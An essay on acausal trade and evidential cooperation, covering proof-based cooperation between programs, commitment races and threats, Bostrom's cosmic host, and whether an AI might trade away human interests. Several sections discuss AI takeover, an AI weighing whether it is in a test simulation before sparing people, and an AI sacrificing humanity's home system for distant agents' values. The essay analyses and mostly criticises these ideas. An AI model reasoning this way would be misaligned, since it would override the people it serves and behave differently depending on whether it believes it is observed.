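Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, gives the example of two civilizations with no contact, one of which values animal welfare while the other values beautiful paperclips. Suppose an AI that cares about animals wants to trade with a distant paperclip maker. It would have to do the following:

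1. Infer that such a partner probably exists, for instance from how often it expects civilizations to arise and what kinds of AI they build.
2. Model the partner's goals, and work out that it wants paperclips and could easily give some animals happy lives.
3. Model the partner's policy, and predict that it will help animals if and only if it expects paperclips in return.
4. Judge whether the partner can predict the AI equally well.
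5. Make the paperclips, without ever learning whether any animals are better off.

The partner can't see whether the AI makes the paperclips at the last step, but a partner that predicts well would have foreseen a decision to keep the resources and done nothing for animals. Whether this gives the AI a reason to make the paperclips is disputed, as in Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT would still keep its resources and make none.

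### Programs that read each other's code

If the AI and its partner each tried to simulate the other in full, neither would ever finish, because each simulation would have to include the other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) solved this problem for programs that play a single prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code.

An older solution was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two such programs form what Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by submitting a different program. The arrangement is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the other defect.

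Barasz and colleagues instead use a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as its logic is sound, nobody can exploit it. It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate:

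1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so a proof of A would make B true, and a proof of B would make A true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so it would make both true.
3. The programs' own logic can establish this from their code. It can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
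4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any sufficiently strong system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof of "A and B" therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

Neither program simulates the other, so there is no endless loop. The same argument doesn't lead to defection, because FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation and defects by default. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They also don't need unlimited time, because a version that checks only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same theorem to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

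FairBot cooperates even with programs that would have cooperated anyway, which is a weakness in trade. Barasz and colleagues compare this to someone with a cold who notices that the virus could have mutated to make her much sicker. She has no reason to reward it by infecting her friends, because the virus was never responding to her choices. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An acausal trader needs a similar test, or it will give things up for outcomes that would have happened anyway.

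No program does best against every opponent. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. *Reframing acausal trolling as acausal patronage* explains that this gives other programs the opposite incentive to the one PrudentBot gives them. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal argument that rules it out.

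### When the partner's code is unknown

An AI cannot read the code of a civilization whose existence it has only inferred. It could write a program that a distant partner might be running and prove how that program would behave, but it couldn't prove that anyone runs it. The partner would have the same problem with the AI. If either guesses the other's program wrongly, it can't rely on its proof to predict what the other will do.

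Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup, followed by the computations, which might take impossibly long. They also leave open what happens if agents reason with probabilities instead of proofs, as a trader with an inferred partner would have to. In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot face a bargaining problem that the theorem doesn't solve. Two AIs might each prove that the other is willing to trade and still have no way to agree on terms, such as how many paperclips a happy animal is worth.

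Critch is more optimistic because he thinks civilizations could write out arguments about each other instead of running simulations, which takes much less computation and avoids the endless loop. A review published with *Acausal normalcy* agrees that abstract reasoning is more practical than simulation, but questions whether Löb's theorem is the right model, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the result far beyond FairBots. The review still predicts that superrational cooperation will have another mathematical justification. *What can we say about the cosmic host* adds that very different civilizations may use different decision theories, which would make their models of one another unreliable.

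### What can go wrong with a deal

Suppose a deal requires the AI to give up 40 of its 1,000 units and would bring it 60 in return. The deal works only if the partner exists, the AI has modeled the partner correctly, and the partner has modeled the AI correctly. If each of these is 80% likely, independently of the others, the deal succeeds about 51% of the time and returns about 31 units on average, for an average net loss of about 9. If each is 90% likely, the AI gains about 4 units on average, before subtracting the computing power it used to find and model the partner. If it has to examine a hundred candidates for every one worth trading with, the search cancels out that gain once it uses about 0.04 units per candidate.

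In ordinary trade, a buyer who receives nothing stops ordering, but an acausal trader never finds out whether its partner delivered, so it can repeat the same modeling mistake in every deal. It may give up resources to benefit agents that don't exist, or agents that exist but have never considered it as a partner.

Armstrong's series of posts *Acausal trade* (2017) describes an obstacle called the "double decrease", in which a partner that is less likely to exist also gives less help if it does exist. Suppose two agents can help each other, and giving x units of value loses the giver x²/2 units. If both agents certainly exist, each should give 1 unit, because beyond that point any further help would take more from the giver than it adds for the recipient. Each then loses half a unit and receives 1, for a gain of half a unit. If each thinks the other is only 50% likely to exist, each should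 give half a unit. Each then loses an eighth of a unit and receives a quarter on average, for a gain of an eighth. Halving the chance that a partner exists therefore cuts the gain by three quarters.

Anything else that makes trade less likely to succeed has a similar effect. Two agents may have goals that are hard to serve together or disagree about fair terms, and one of them may have been designed not to trade at all. An AI with unusual goals should expect few offers, because it cannot announce that it exists, but it also loses little by refusing to trade. If there are enormous numbers of potential partners, a lot of trade could still take place despite these barriers.

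### Deals with agents that might have existed

An AI might also feel bound by deals with agents it knows don't exist. Armstrong imagines telling an agent that it had a 50% chance of coming into existence with completely different values. If the two possible agents could have negotiated beforehand, they might have agreed that whichever one came to exist would partly serve the other's values. An AI with 1,000 units of resources that kept such a bargain by dividing them equally would use 500 on goals that nobody holds.

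Armstrong argues that an agent has no reason to make a deal with an alternative agent that could have existed in its place but doesn't. An agent that expects to meet the coin-tossing predictor can profit by committing in advance to pay. But an agent can't commit to anything before it exists, and once it exists, a deal with its absent alternative only brings it a loss.

There are exceptions. The AI might be a simulation someone is running to negotiate the deal, or a large network of agents might enforce such deals. The worlds where the other agent exists might also be real, and the AI might care about them, but then this is ordinary acausal trade. An AI that was updateless from its first moment might keep the bargain anyway. Armstrong answers that humans aren't updateless in this way and have no reason to build an AI that is.

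### Making an AI responsive on purpose

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposed deliberately giving distant agents influence over an AI, as a fallback in case people couldn't work out how to give it good values. Bostrom hoped that some alien AIs would have values closer to human ones. In the original "Hail Mary" version, the AI would copy whatever it believed alien superintelligences would build. In another, it would follow the instructions it predicted they would give if someone described its situation to them. It could also look for beacons that aliens had built for such AIs to find, at least in its model of the world.

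Bostrom's new suggestion was to use acausal trade. He would give the AI a "porous" value, which concerns a very large region but takes almost no room to satisfy in any part of it. For example, the AI might want every region the size of the observable universe to contain a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. It can't build cookies in other regions, but alien AIs there could do so using very few resources, in exchange for some influence over what it does in its own region.

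Leaving out a tiny extra term, and assuming that the AI's main goals have positive value, he combines the two kinds of value as follows:

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

Here U₁ is how well the AI achieves its main goals, U₂ is the share of alien AIs that build a cookie, and γ is the weight on cookies. Suppose the AI controls 100 billion galaxies, U₁ is proportional to the galaxies it keeps, and γ is 0.1. If no aliens would otherwise build cookies, persuading 1% of them to do so raises U by 0.1%, so the AI would give up about 100 million galaxies for it. Bostrom gives the figure as a billion, which is ten times what his formula implies. The AI would give up about 9 billion galaxies, 9% of its total, to get every alien AI to build a cookie.

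That is a fair trade by the AI's combined values. But judged by its main goals alone, the AI has given away up to 9% of its resources for copies of a file that nobody had any reason to want until its designers made the AI want them. The designers might accept this as a form of insurance, but if the AI is wrong about the aliens, it gives up galaxies and no one makes the copies.

Bostrom describes several ways the scheme could fail. Aliens must be able to guess what the cookie is, although a superintelligence could build a septillion candidates with few resources. If the AI counts the share of all superintelligences that build cookies, aliens have a reason to copy themselves to gain influence, and might waste resources worth as much as all the influence at stake. He therefore suggests counting only AIs that arose independently. If too many aliens take part, each one's share of the influence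 falls until it is worth no more than the resources needed to build a cookie, so the AI should care only about the nearest ones. If many AIs want cookies, aliens may build every plausible kind anyway, and each AI then gets its cookies without giving anything in return. To prevent this, an AI could count only cookies that aliens built specifically to trade with it, but it would then have to infer their reasons as well as their actions.

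If the AI wants cookies, distant agents have little to threaten it with. The worst they can do is make none, which is what they would have done without a deal. Most values leave an AI more open to threats. For example, an AI that cares about animals everywhere can lose a great deal if a distant agent decides to harm them.

### Offers and threats

An AI that compares only the results of agreeing and refusing will treat offers and threats alike. Suppose one agent will do something worth 60 units to the AI if the AI gives up 40, while another will harm the AI by 60 units unless it gives up 40. In both cases, agreeing leaves the AI 20 units better off than refusing.

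| | Other agent never considers the AI | AI pays | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| Threat | 1,000 | 960 | 940 |

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what would have happened if the other agent had never considered the AI. An offer leaves the AI at least as well off as it would have been in that case, while a threat makes it worse off whatever it does. Since the two agents have no other contact, a threat works only if the AI models the agent making it, so the modeling that makes acausal trade possible also exposes the AI to threats.

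### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who judge acts purely by their expected consequences are "bullies" and "cowards". They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat themselves unless they worry about their reputation. This can make it very valuable to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

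Among distant agents, committing first means committing before thinking about the others, regardless of clock time. Each agent gradually learns about the others by reasoning and adapts to the commitments it has discovered so far, so an agent that commits first can make the others adapt to it. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it is tempting for an agent to become updateless early, before it understands what it is committing to.

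Suppose two AIs have 100 units to divide. Each can commit to demanding 70 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each, and if only one commits, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both commit, they get nothing. Committing gives an AI more on average whenever the chance that the other has committed is below 40%. If each commits with 40% probability, they both get nothing 16% of the time and receive 42 units each on average, instead of the 50 each would get if both stayed flexible.

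This calculation treats the two choices as independent. If the AIs reason alike and follow EDT, each will see its own commitment as evidence that the other has committed too, which gives it a strong reason to stay flexible. Correlation could therefore prevent some of these races, but it is least dependable between very different agents, who have the most to bargain over.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and severely punish bullying. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they eventually meet, their commitments to punish force them into war over a modest disagreement about fairness. In the cake example, players who followed these two rules still gained from cooperating, because nobody punished anyone.

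One objection is that a superintelligence wouldn't be so foolish. Kokotajlo replies that AIs would face pressure to commit early, while they still understood little, even though all of them would benefit from waiting to learn more. Another objection is that costly fights and devastating threats are fairly rare among people. But an AI could make a binding commitment just by changing its code, and it might not believe that it belongs to a population of powerful agents who would take advantage of it if it gave in. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and calls the argument "vaguely stated and weakly held".

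### Refusing to reward threats

An agent that makes a threat usually gains only if its target gives in, and carrying out the threat may leave the agent worse off. If the agent can foresee that the AI will refuse, it has no reason to threaten the AI. With the figures in the table, giving in saves the AI 20 units each time a threat is genuine, but the AI still loses less overall by refusing if that reduces the number of threats by more than a third.

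*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), recommends that an AI commit to refusing threats before it simulates any other agent. The AI would also commit to retaliating with half the harm an aggressor does to it. If both sides followed this rule, each round of retaliation would be half as large as the last, so an initial harm of 60 units could never lead to more than 120 in total.

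Soon after *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* was posted, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The updated version no longer relies on the idea that an AI can easily resist distant influence by committing before it simulates anyone. The author now thinks the solution might still stop a small clash between two sides' commitments from escalating into a disaster.

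To refuse threats, an AI also has to tell them from hard bargains, and agents with different ideas of fairness will draw that line in different places. Refusal works only against agents that predict the AI correctly and adapt to that prediction. An agent that committed to its threats before considering how the AI would respond may carry them out anyway, in which case the AI loses 60 units instead of 40.

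### Shared compromises and norms

An AI might avoid the problem by not bargaining with individual agents. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* argues that ECL implies a single best compromise among all the values in the universe, and that anyone who departs from it misses gains from trade. An AI following this compromise would give its own values very little weight and would not need to predict any particular partner's demands.

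This is an advantage of ECL, since an agent that makes a threat gets nothing from an AI that ignores individual demands. But there may be many efficient compromises, and threats could affect which one the agents choose by worsening one side's disagreement point, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. Suppose two agents divide 100 units by the Nash solution. If both would get nothing without an agreement, they get 50 each. If the first could credibly threaten to leave the second with -20 units instead, the same rule would give the first agent 60 and the second 40. A compromise avoids this only if its participants agree to exclude threats from the disagreement point.

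Critch accepts that distant agents may have something to offer one another, but thinks deals between pairs of them matter much less than norms that many would accept. A civilization could serve many others at once by working out what they broadly value, instead of searching for one partner with an unusual goal, such as making paperclips. It could also help decide which norms to support, and refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes. If enough civilizations refused to reward threats, threats would not be worth making, even if a few targets still gave in.

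Critch suggests that many of these norms would concern respect for boundaries, meaning the separations between one agent's domain and another's, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. For example, civilizations might need consent before sending copies of themselves into each other's regions. Most species want to go on existing, so they would also be unlikely to support a norm against it. Critch compares the search for such norms to moral philosophy, in which people have long asked what everyone could agree to.

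The review of *Acausal normalcy* finds the emphasis on boundaries plausible but notes that Critch has offered little compelling mathematics to support it. Human moral thinking may also be a poor guide to what distant civilizations accept. For example, if most of them hated logarithmic spirals for some reason humans cannot guess, there would be a norm against spirals that nobody on Earth knows about. Some agents might also have little to fear from others and therefore little reason to treat them well.

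In 2024, Bostrom also wrote about norms among advanced civilizations, which he thinks could arise partly because the civilizations model one another's choices. But he allows that they might work against one another or fight. *What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes norms, which last because many agents expect one another to comply, from rules that a stronger party can impose with almost no effort. An AI that mistook a powerful agent's demands for a norm and complied would be giving in to a threat.

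Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey norms such as one against threats. Such a norm would therefore protect an AI only from agents that had discovered it and chosen to follow it.

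## Whether humans' interests could be traded away

The calculations so far treat the AI's goals as a single quantity. If the AI acts on behalf of people, that quantity combines two kinds of interest, and distant agents can advance only one of them in return. A deal could therefore increase the total and still ruin the people the AI was supposed to serve.

### Local and universe-wide interests

People want things for themselves and their planet, such as staying alive, raising their children and deciding how their societies work. Many also want things for the universe as a whole, such as less suffering wherever it occurs. To tell these apart, Finnveden imagines a person who accepts that her choices have acausal effects on an enormous number of worlds very different from her own. Her values are universe-wide if she would then say that most of the impact she cares about is on those distant worlds.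 Finnveden thinks most people have both kinds of values, and treats ECL as advice on what to bargain for on behalf of the universe-wide ones.

ECL can do little for the local part of people's interests. A distant agent can relieve suffering on its own planets, which helps a woman here who cares about suffering anywhere, but it cannot keep her daughter alive. Bostrom describes a similar problem among AIs. If every superintelligence wants high reward for itself, building another one does little for the others, because each wants the reward to go to a different recipient.

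Local interests seem to make up a large part of what people want. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and usually prefer local causes even when the money would do more good abroad.

Suppose an AI controls 1,000 star systems on humanity's behalf, and everyone alive lives in the same one. Its designers have told it to add local and universe-wide value together. People's interest in their home system counts for 100 units, and each other system yields 1 unit of universe-wide value if the AI keeps it. As in Forethought's consensium example, cooperation is worth a thousand times as much, so each system the AI gives up yields 1,000 units.

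| | Local value | Universe-wide value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps everything | 100 | 999 | 1,099 |
| It gives up all but the home system | 100 | 999,000 | 999,100 |
| It gives up everything | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The AI gives up the home system too, because 1,000 units outweigh 100. Its total rises by 900, and everyone alive loses their home and perhaps their life. ECL has worked in this example, since the distant agents exist, cooperate, and produce exactly what the AI expected.

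By reserving the home system, the AI would give up only 0.1% of the possible total. That share shrinks as the AI's territory grows. If it controlled 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, one star system would be one part in 10^22 of its resources.

Giving local interests a heavier weight protects them less than reserving a share for them, because a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh them. Forethought illustrates how far this could go with a formula in which each of 10 billion people has $10,000. A person gets √x units of value from spending x dollars on basics such as food and shelter, 0.025 units from each dollar spent on simulations of themselves, and 5 × 10^-12 units from each dollar that anyone spends on consensium.

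If people can't coordinate, each spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations. If they all coordinate, each dollar that one person moves to consensium goes along with $10 billion in total. They then cut their spending on basics to $100 each and put everything else into consensium. In general, if each dollar goes along with M dollars, the best amount to spend on basics is

x = (10^11 / M)²

With the multiplier of 10^30 that Forethought considers possible under ECL, spending on basics would fall to 10^-38 dollars per person, and everyone would starve. Forethought doesn't apply the formula this way. But an AI that used such a formula to define what people want would conclude that they had agreed to starve, although real people would not agree to that for any amount of consensium.

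### What a compromise might ask of people

Defenders of ECL such as Oesterheld can reply that human values lose influence here but gain it elsewhere. In Finnveden's example, two factions compete for influence. If supporters of faction A work on a goal that both factions share, A loses a little influence on this planet. But their choice is evidence that distant supporters of faction B do the same, which gives A more influence on those planets. This is a good reply to someone who wants A's ideals to spread through the universe, but it doesn't help someone who wants to live under those ideals here.

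Living people might also have little say in the compromise. Oesterheld compares ECL with preference utilitarianism, the view that everyone's preferences should count. ECL directly counts only cooperators' preferences, usually in proportion to their power, so a cooperating billionaire gets far more weight than a cooperating beggar. Oesterheld says most people would consider this unethical. If an AI controlled nearly everything, people could be in the beggar's position. Those who reject acausal reasoning would not count as cooperators at all, so their interests would count only to the extent that cooperators cared about them.

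Ordinarily, ECL gives even a disinterested outsider a reason to promote peace. In Oesterheld's example, two parties get 2 units each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other party gets nothing. If both parties' values are equally common among cooperators elsewhere, an outsider who accepts ECL should care about the sum of their payoffs. The sum is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so the outsider should urge each party to cooperate.

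Oesterheld adds the condition that peace must not harm a third group of cooperators, and describes in a footnote how it might do so. Peace between nuclear powers is good for all of them, but suppose humanity would survive a nuclear war and recover quickly. The survivors would have lived through chaos, and some would have used violence. Even after order returned, they might care less about violence toward animals, criminals, the weak and the poor. If enough agents elsewhere wanted societies with such values, ECL would recommend sabotaging cooperation between nuclear powers.

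Oesterheld doesn't find this conclusion plausible. It depends on more assumptions than his other recommendations, and those assumptions are less likely. Hardship can also make people more compassionate. He expects survivors to become more tribal, which might make their values less important to a compromise. The agents who preferred the survivors' society would also need a great deal of influence. If they gained as much from the war as other cooperators lost, they would need more than half the total weight, but he thinks nearly all value systems reject war and premature death.

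These are good reasons to think that ECL would not favor a nuclear war, but they all concern what distant agents are likely to want. None of them rules out killing people here if doing so would raise the total. Under an unrestricted compromise, people's safety would depend on the AI's estimate of alien preferences.

Human extinction could also look less bad under ECL. If humans died out, aliens would eventually settle some of the space that humans would have used. Finnveden estimates that about a third of the space humans could reach before anyone else would stay empty without them. Intelligence might also evolve again on Earth. If the chance that it doesn't is one in three, the expected share left empty is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 10%. Someone who used to give alien values no weight and now valued them as much as her own would therefore consider extinction about a tenth as bad as before.

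Finnveden thinks this greatly overstates the effect, because he doubts that ECL would give alien values more than half the weight of one's own. If he is right, at least half the loss would remain. He adds that the calculation is for universe-wide values that rise roughly in line with resources, and that other values would be less affected. The calculation also doesn't count the deaths of everyone now alive.

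Finnveden applies similar reasoning to a misaligned AI that takes control from humans. If many distant AIs that accept ECL approve of its values, its takeover would be at least slightly good, because people would have reason to benefit those distant AIs. He expects the effect to be minor, partly because the AI that took over might not accept ECL or have universe-wide values. He also doubts that its values would deserve more than half the weight of one's own. Still, if the AI's goals were far more common among cooperators than human goals, its takeover could in principle be better than human control under the compromise.

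### The cosmic host

In his draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom argues that people may have a duty to defer to distant powers. He calls these powers the "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation that contains Earth, or a god. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists and may have norms that people have reason to respect.

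Some of these reasons are prudential, because people's own interests may depend on whether they conform, and others are moral. If several passengers in a train's sleeping compartment have all asked to keep the window open, the remaining passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if she is strong enough to close it. Similarly, a new immigrant may have reason to obey laws that she had no part in making and considers mildly harmful. Bostrom also asks why humans would be better judges of moral truth, if there is any, than beings who surpass them in almost every other kind of knowledge.

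He concludes that people should design any superintelligence to be a good "cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms and cooperates broadly. He writes that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other beings on Earth "may be objectionable and unwise". At the extreme, an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it came to believe the host preferred this.

Such an AI would not necessarily sacrifice people. Bostrom allows that the norms may let each civilization use part of its resources for its own purposes, but the civilization would not decide how large that part is. He lists several possible ways to divide influence, including one vote per person, one per civilization, one per joule of free energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilizations. He thinks people should not simply pick the scheme they find fairest and insist on it. With one vote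 per joule, people on a single planet would have almost no influence.

The host might also prefer a future that humans control. Bostrom observes that people would much rather have a guaranteed galaxy than a 1% chance of a hundred galaxies. An AI that served such easily satisfied values would leave more for others than one that always wanted more. But if misaligned AIs tended to share a single goal, a host made up mostly of such AIs might prefer the next civilization to fail at alignment too. Bostrom also tentatively suggests that the host would dislike delays that significantly raised the chance of humans never building superintelligence. Its wishes could therefore conflict with those of people who want a long pause.

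The choice on the train is much easier than the one an AI would face. The passengers have said what they want, and an open window is a small burden. Nobody has heard from a cosmic host, and an AI that guessed its norms wrongly could take things people need for the sake of a rule that doesn't exist. Bostrom presents his draft as an exploration that does not cover every relevant consideration.

Critch expects less conflict between acausal reasoning and human interests. In *Acausal normalcy*, he argues that acausal considerations mostly add a little support to widely accepted values such as nonviolence, honesty and mercy. But he doesn't think these considerations solve the problem of humanity's survival or make it less important.

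### Who could agree to a deal

People can reasonably give up some of their local interests for a larger cause, but ECL doesn't require anyone to ask them. Forethought points out that ordinary cooperation on shared goals works best when power is widely distributed and many people contribute. Under ECL, even a world dictator would have a strong incentive to fund those goals, because the other contributors are elsewhere in the universe. So would an AI that controls everything, and its choice would be just as much evidence about what distant agents do even if everyone on Earth objected.

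Unanimous consent would be nearly impossible to get. Forethought discusses contracts that fund a shared good only if everyone who values it agrees to pay, so a single refusal, even an irrational one, would stop the project. Governments avoid this problem by taxing people whether or not they value what the money buys, and Forethought considers that the best available way to fund shared goals on Earth. But a majority with strong universe-wide values could then vote to give away what everyone needs, and voters with only local values would get nothing in return.

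People would also find it hard to give informed consent to ECL. In Oesterheld's example of the two cake machines, learning the flavor gave one agent a reason to abandon the agreement. If people voted after learning how well their values would do, those who stood to lose could refuse, and similar agents elsewhere would probably refuse too. If they voted before, they might agree to a deal they would have rejected with better information.

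Finnveden would leave most such decisions to a wiser future civilization. He thinks it is important that humanity eventually understands these questions, but he is mainly looking for irreversible mistakes that could happen sooner, such as unwise commitments. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and people are more competent.

### Whether distant agents would pay to protect people

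Acausal trade might instead save people from an AI that didn't care about them. If the AI wanted only paperclips, a distant agent who cared about humans could make paperclips in exchange for the AI letting humans live. Finnveden mentions that an AI sympathetic to ECL might give humanity "a solar-system-sized utopia" instead of killing everyone. But this would require distant agents who cared specifically about preserving civilizations like ours, and who preferred that to anything else they could get with the same resources.

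The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued against this hope in 2022. On his account, an AI with a good decision theory cooperates only if that gets it more of what it wants, and takes everything if its partner's behavior doesn't depend on its own. Suppose people release an AI because it seems to have a 50% chance of sharing the universe with them. They would also have released an AI that looked the same but intended to share nothing, so the AI gains nothing by sharing. Soares also thought that distant sympathizers would mostly use their resources where flourishing lives took fewer resources to create, rather than in a region where they had to compensate a hostile AI.

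Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replies with a proposal for humans who succeed in building an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe:

1. They run many simulations of civilizations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
2. If an AI takes over a simulated Earth, they watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent other dangerous AIs from arising and alter itself so that it will never harm people, who must be free to live on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes capable of finding out whether it is in a simulation.
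3. An AI that passes gets 10 real planets to use as it likes, within some moral limits. One that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.
4. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't being tested, so it has a reason to spare the people there.

By sparing people, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if its world is a simulation. If q is the probability that it is in a simulation, sparing people is better when 10q > 1 − q, that is, when q is above about 9%. Even an AI that follows CDT could accept this argument, because in a simulation, sparing people would cause it to receive the reward.

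Matolcsi argues that this proposal avoids Soares's earlier objections. The simulators would have the resources of many galaxies instead of today's computers. They would ask for one planet and offer ten in return, whereas some proposals that Soares criticized asked for half the universe and offered less. They also would not threaten to harm an AI that refused.

Humans who had succeeded would have to give up resources for all this. Someone who wanted as much total welfare as possible might refuse, because ten planets can hold more happy people than one. Matolcsi would still give up the resources, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. His proposal reverses the trade in the example of the 1,000 star systems, where the AI sacrificed people's local interests to promote universe-wide values. People who were already safe would give up resources that could have served those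 values, to protect the local interests of people who were not safe.

The AI might also give up more than one planet by sparing people, because the fastest way to start settling space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are also expanding, Matolcsi estimates that the AI might lose up to one part in 100 million from a year's delay. Ten planets would be far too little to make up for that. He thinks enough people would contribute to raise the offer to one part in 10 million of humanity's resources.

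### How likely a friendly partner must be

An AI might compare what it gives up in worlds where it wins with what it receives in worlds where humans win. Suppose humans succeed in a share s of the relevant worlds and an AI takes over in the rest. Each successful civilization must then hand over at least (1 − s)/s star systems for every star system that each victorious AI spares.

| Share of worlds where humans succeed | Minimum payment per star system spared |
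|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in a billion | About a billion |
| 1 in 2^75 | About 4 × 10^22 |

In the last row, all the stars within a civilization's reach would not be enough to trade for even one. Soares uses this figure, the chance of correctly predicting 75 coin tosses in a row, as the threshold at which trade becomes impossible. He also points out that running more simulations would not help with an AI that reasons this way, since it cares about the total it is offered. Matolcsi agrees, but would still run many simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons less consistently.

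This threshold may matter even if the chance of success seems far above it. Soares distinguishes between a person's uncertainty and the share of worlds in which humans succeed. Someone might give humanity even odds because she doesn't know how hard it is to align an AI. If the task is far beyond people's present abilities, they will fail in almost every future that branches off from today, and hardly any survivors will be left to trade on behalf of humans in the other futures.

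Matolcsi replies that people in histories that diverged 200 years ago, or other civilizations much like this one, could also compensate the AI, not just people in futures that branch off from today. Soares accepts that different people would be born if history were rerun from 50 years ago, and that this could easily change the outcome. He objects that less closely related civilizations would have many more failed worlds to save and less reason to care about any particular one. He adds that closely related civilizations would care more, but nearly all of them would be dead.

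Matolcsi and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, also argue that the threshold is hard to reconcile with Soares's own choice of career. Suppose Soares's existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in 10 billion. Whether he or a sibling was conceived may have depended on a single random event, at least as likely as a coin landing heads. If so, that event changed humanity's chances by far more than one in 2^75. Soares replies that in some worlds he considers plausible, the chance of success from now on is above the threshold. He still guesses that if Earth is on course for disaster, saving it now would take more than 75 lucky events, but he says he has not thought about this in detail.

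The argument about Soares's career makes such extreme odds look unlikely, but it doesn't show that trade would succeed. Even if one world in a billion survived, each survivor would have a billion others to rescue. Survivors would also have to compete with other traders. In Soares's example, an AI in another doomed world might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI in this world turned its last planet into staples. He thinks that if anyone trades to save people, it will more likely be a coalition of kind aliens than humans from a luckier history, and that aliens might simply buy stored copies of human minds.

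In another comment, Lucius Bushnaq points out that an AI that had taken over could also run simulations to reassure its younger self that it could safely ignore people's interests. He expects the result to resemble a settlement between unequal opponents. If humans had only a small chance of winning, they would get a correspondingly small share of the universe, which might be enough to keep them alive for a year but not for a billion years. Greenblatt thinks one part in 100 million of the expected resources would probably be enough to keep the AI from killing people.

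The plan also depends on whether the survivors would keep their promise. A commenter named Buck advises people not to commit to the scheme now, because acausal trade could be dangerous, and to think carefully about it once they are safe. Wei Dai doubts that they could commit at all. He compares them to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi fears that the survivors, once safe, might decide that ten planets were too much to give up. Another commenter replies that a young AI would not know what the survivors would decide either, and might still spare people if the odds of them keeping the promise were even.

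Even if a trade succeeded, many people might die before it helped them. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might use weapons of mass destruction to take control quickly, since losing part of a ten-planet reward would matter little compared with winning the universe. He quotes Paul Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

### Simulations and trade

Simulations of worlds like this one might be common even if nobody wanted to rescue the people in them. Davidson (2026), in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, observes that human civilization is just short of being able to make lasting deals with distant agents. Simulating it would show who held power after advanced AI arrived, what they wanted and whether they were willing to trade. Davidson argues that this information would be valuable to traders whatever the simulation was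 for, so someone who ran one for entertainment could sell them the results.

Davidson is not very sure of this, despite the confident title. One critic replies that every known decision theory has serious problems, so it isn't clear that acausal trade works at all. The simulators might also reject acausal trade, or find that humans have nothing they want. Davidson answers that simulation-based trade can work even under causal decision theory, and that only some powerful agents need to accept a decision theory that supports acausal trade.

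The critic also raises the problem of free riding. There are too many civilizations for anyone to simulate them all, so traders would have to study a sample and rely on statistics. A civilization that gave nothing could still benefit from others' generosity, and if enough civilizations gave nothing, trade might collapse. One reply is that if every civilization simulated a million others, each would be simulated a million times on average. Simulators could then help only the civilizations they saw helping others, though it isn't clear that they would all settle on this rule.

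If Davidson is right, the traders would look for whoever held power. Where an AI had taken control, they would study its goals and make their offers to it. The people on its planet would benefit only if the traders or the AI already cared what happened to them.

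## How the possible loss could be limited

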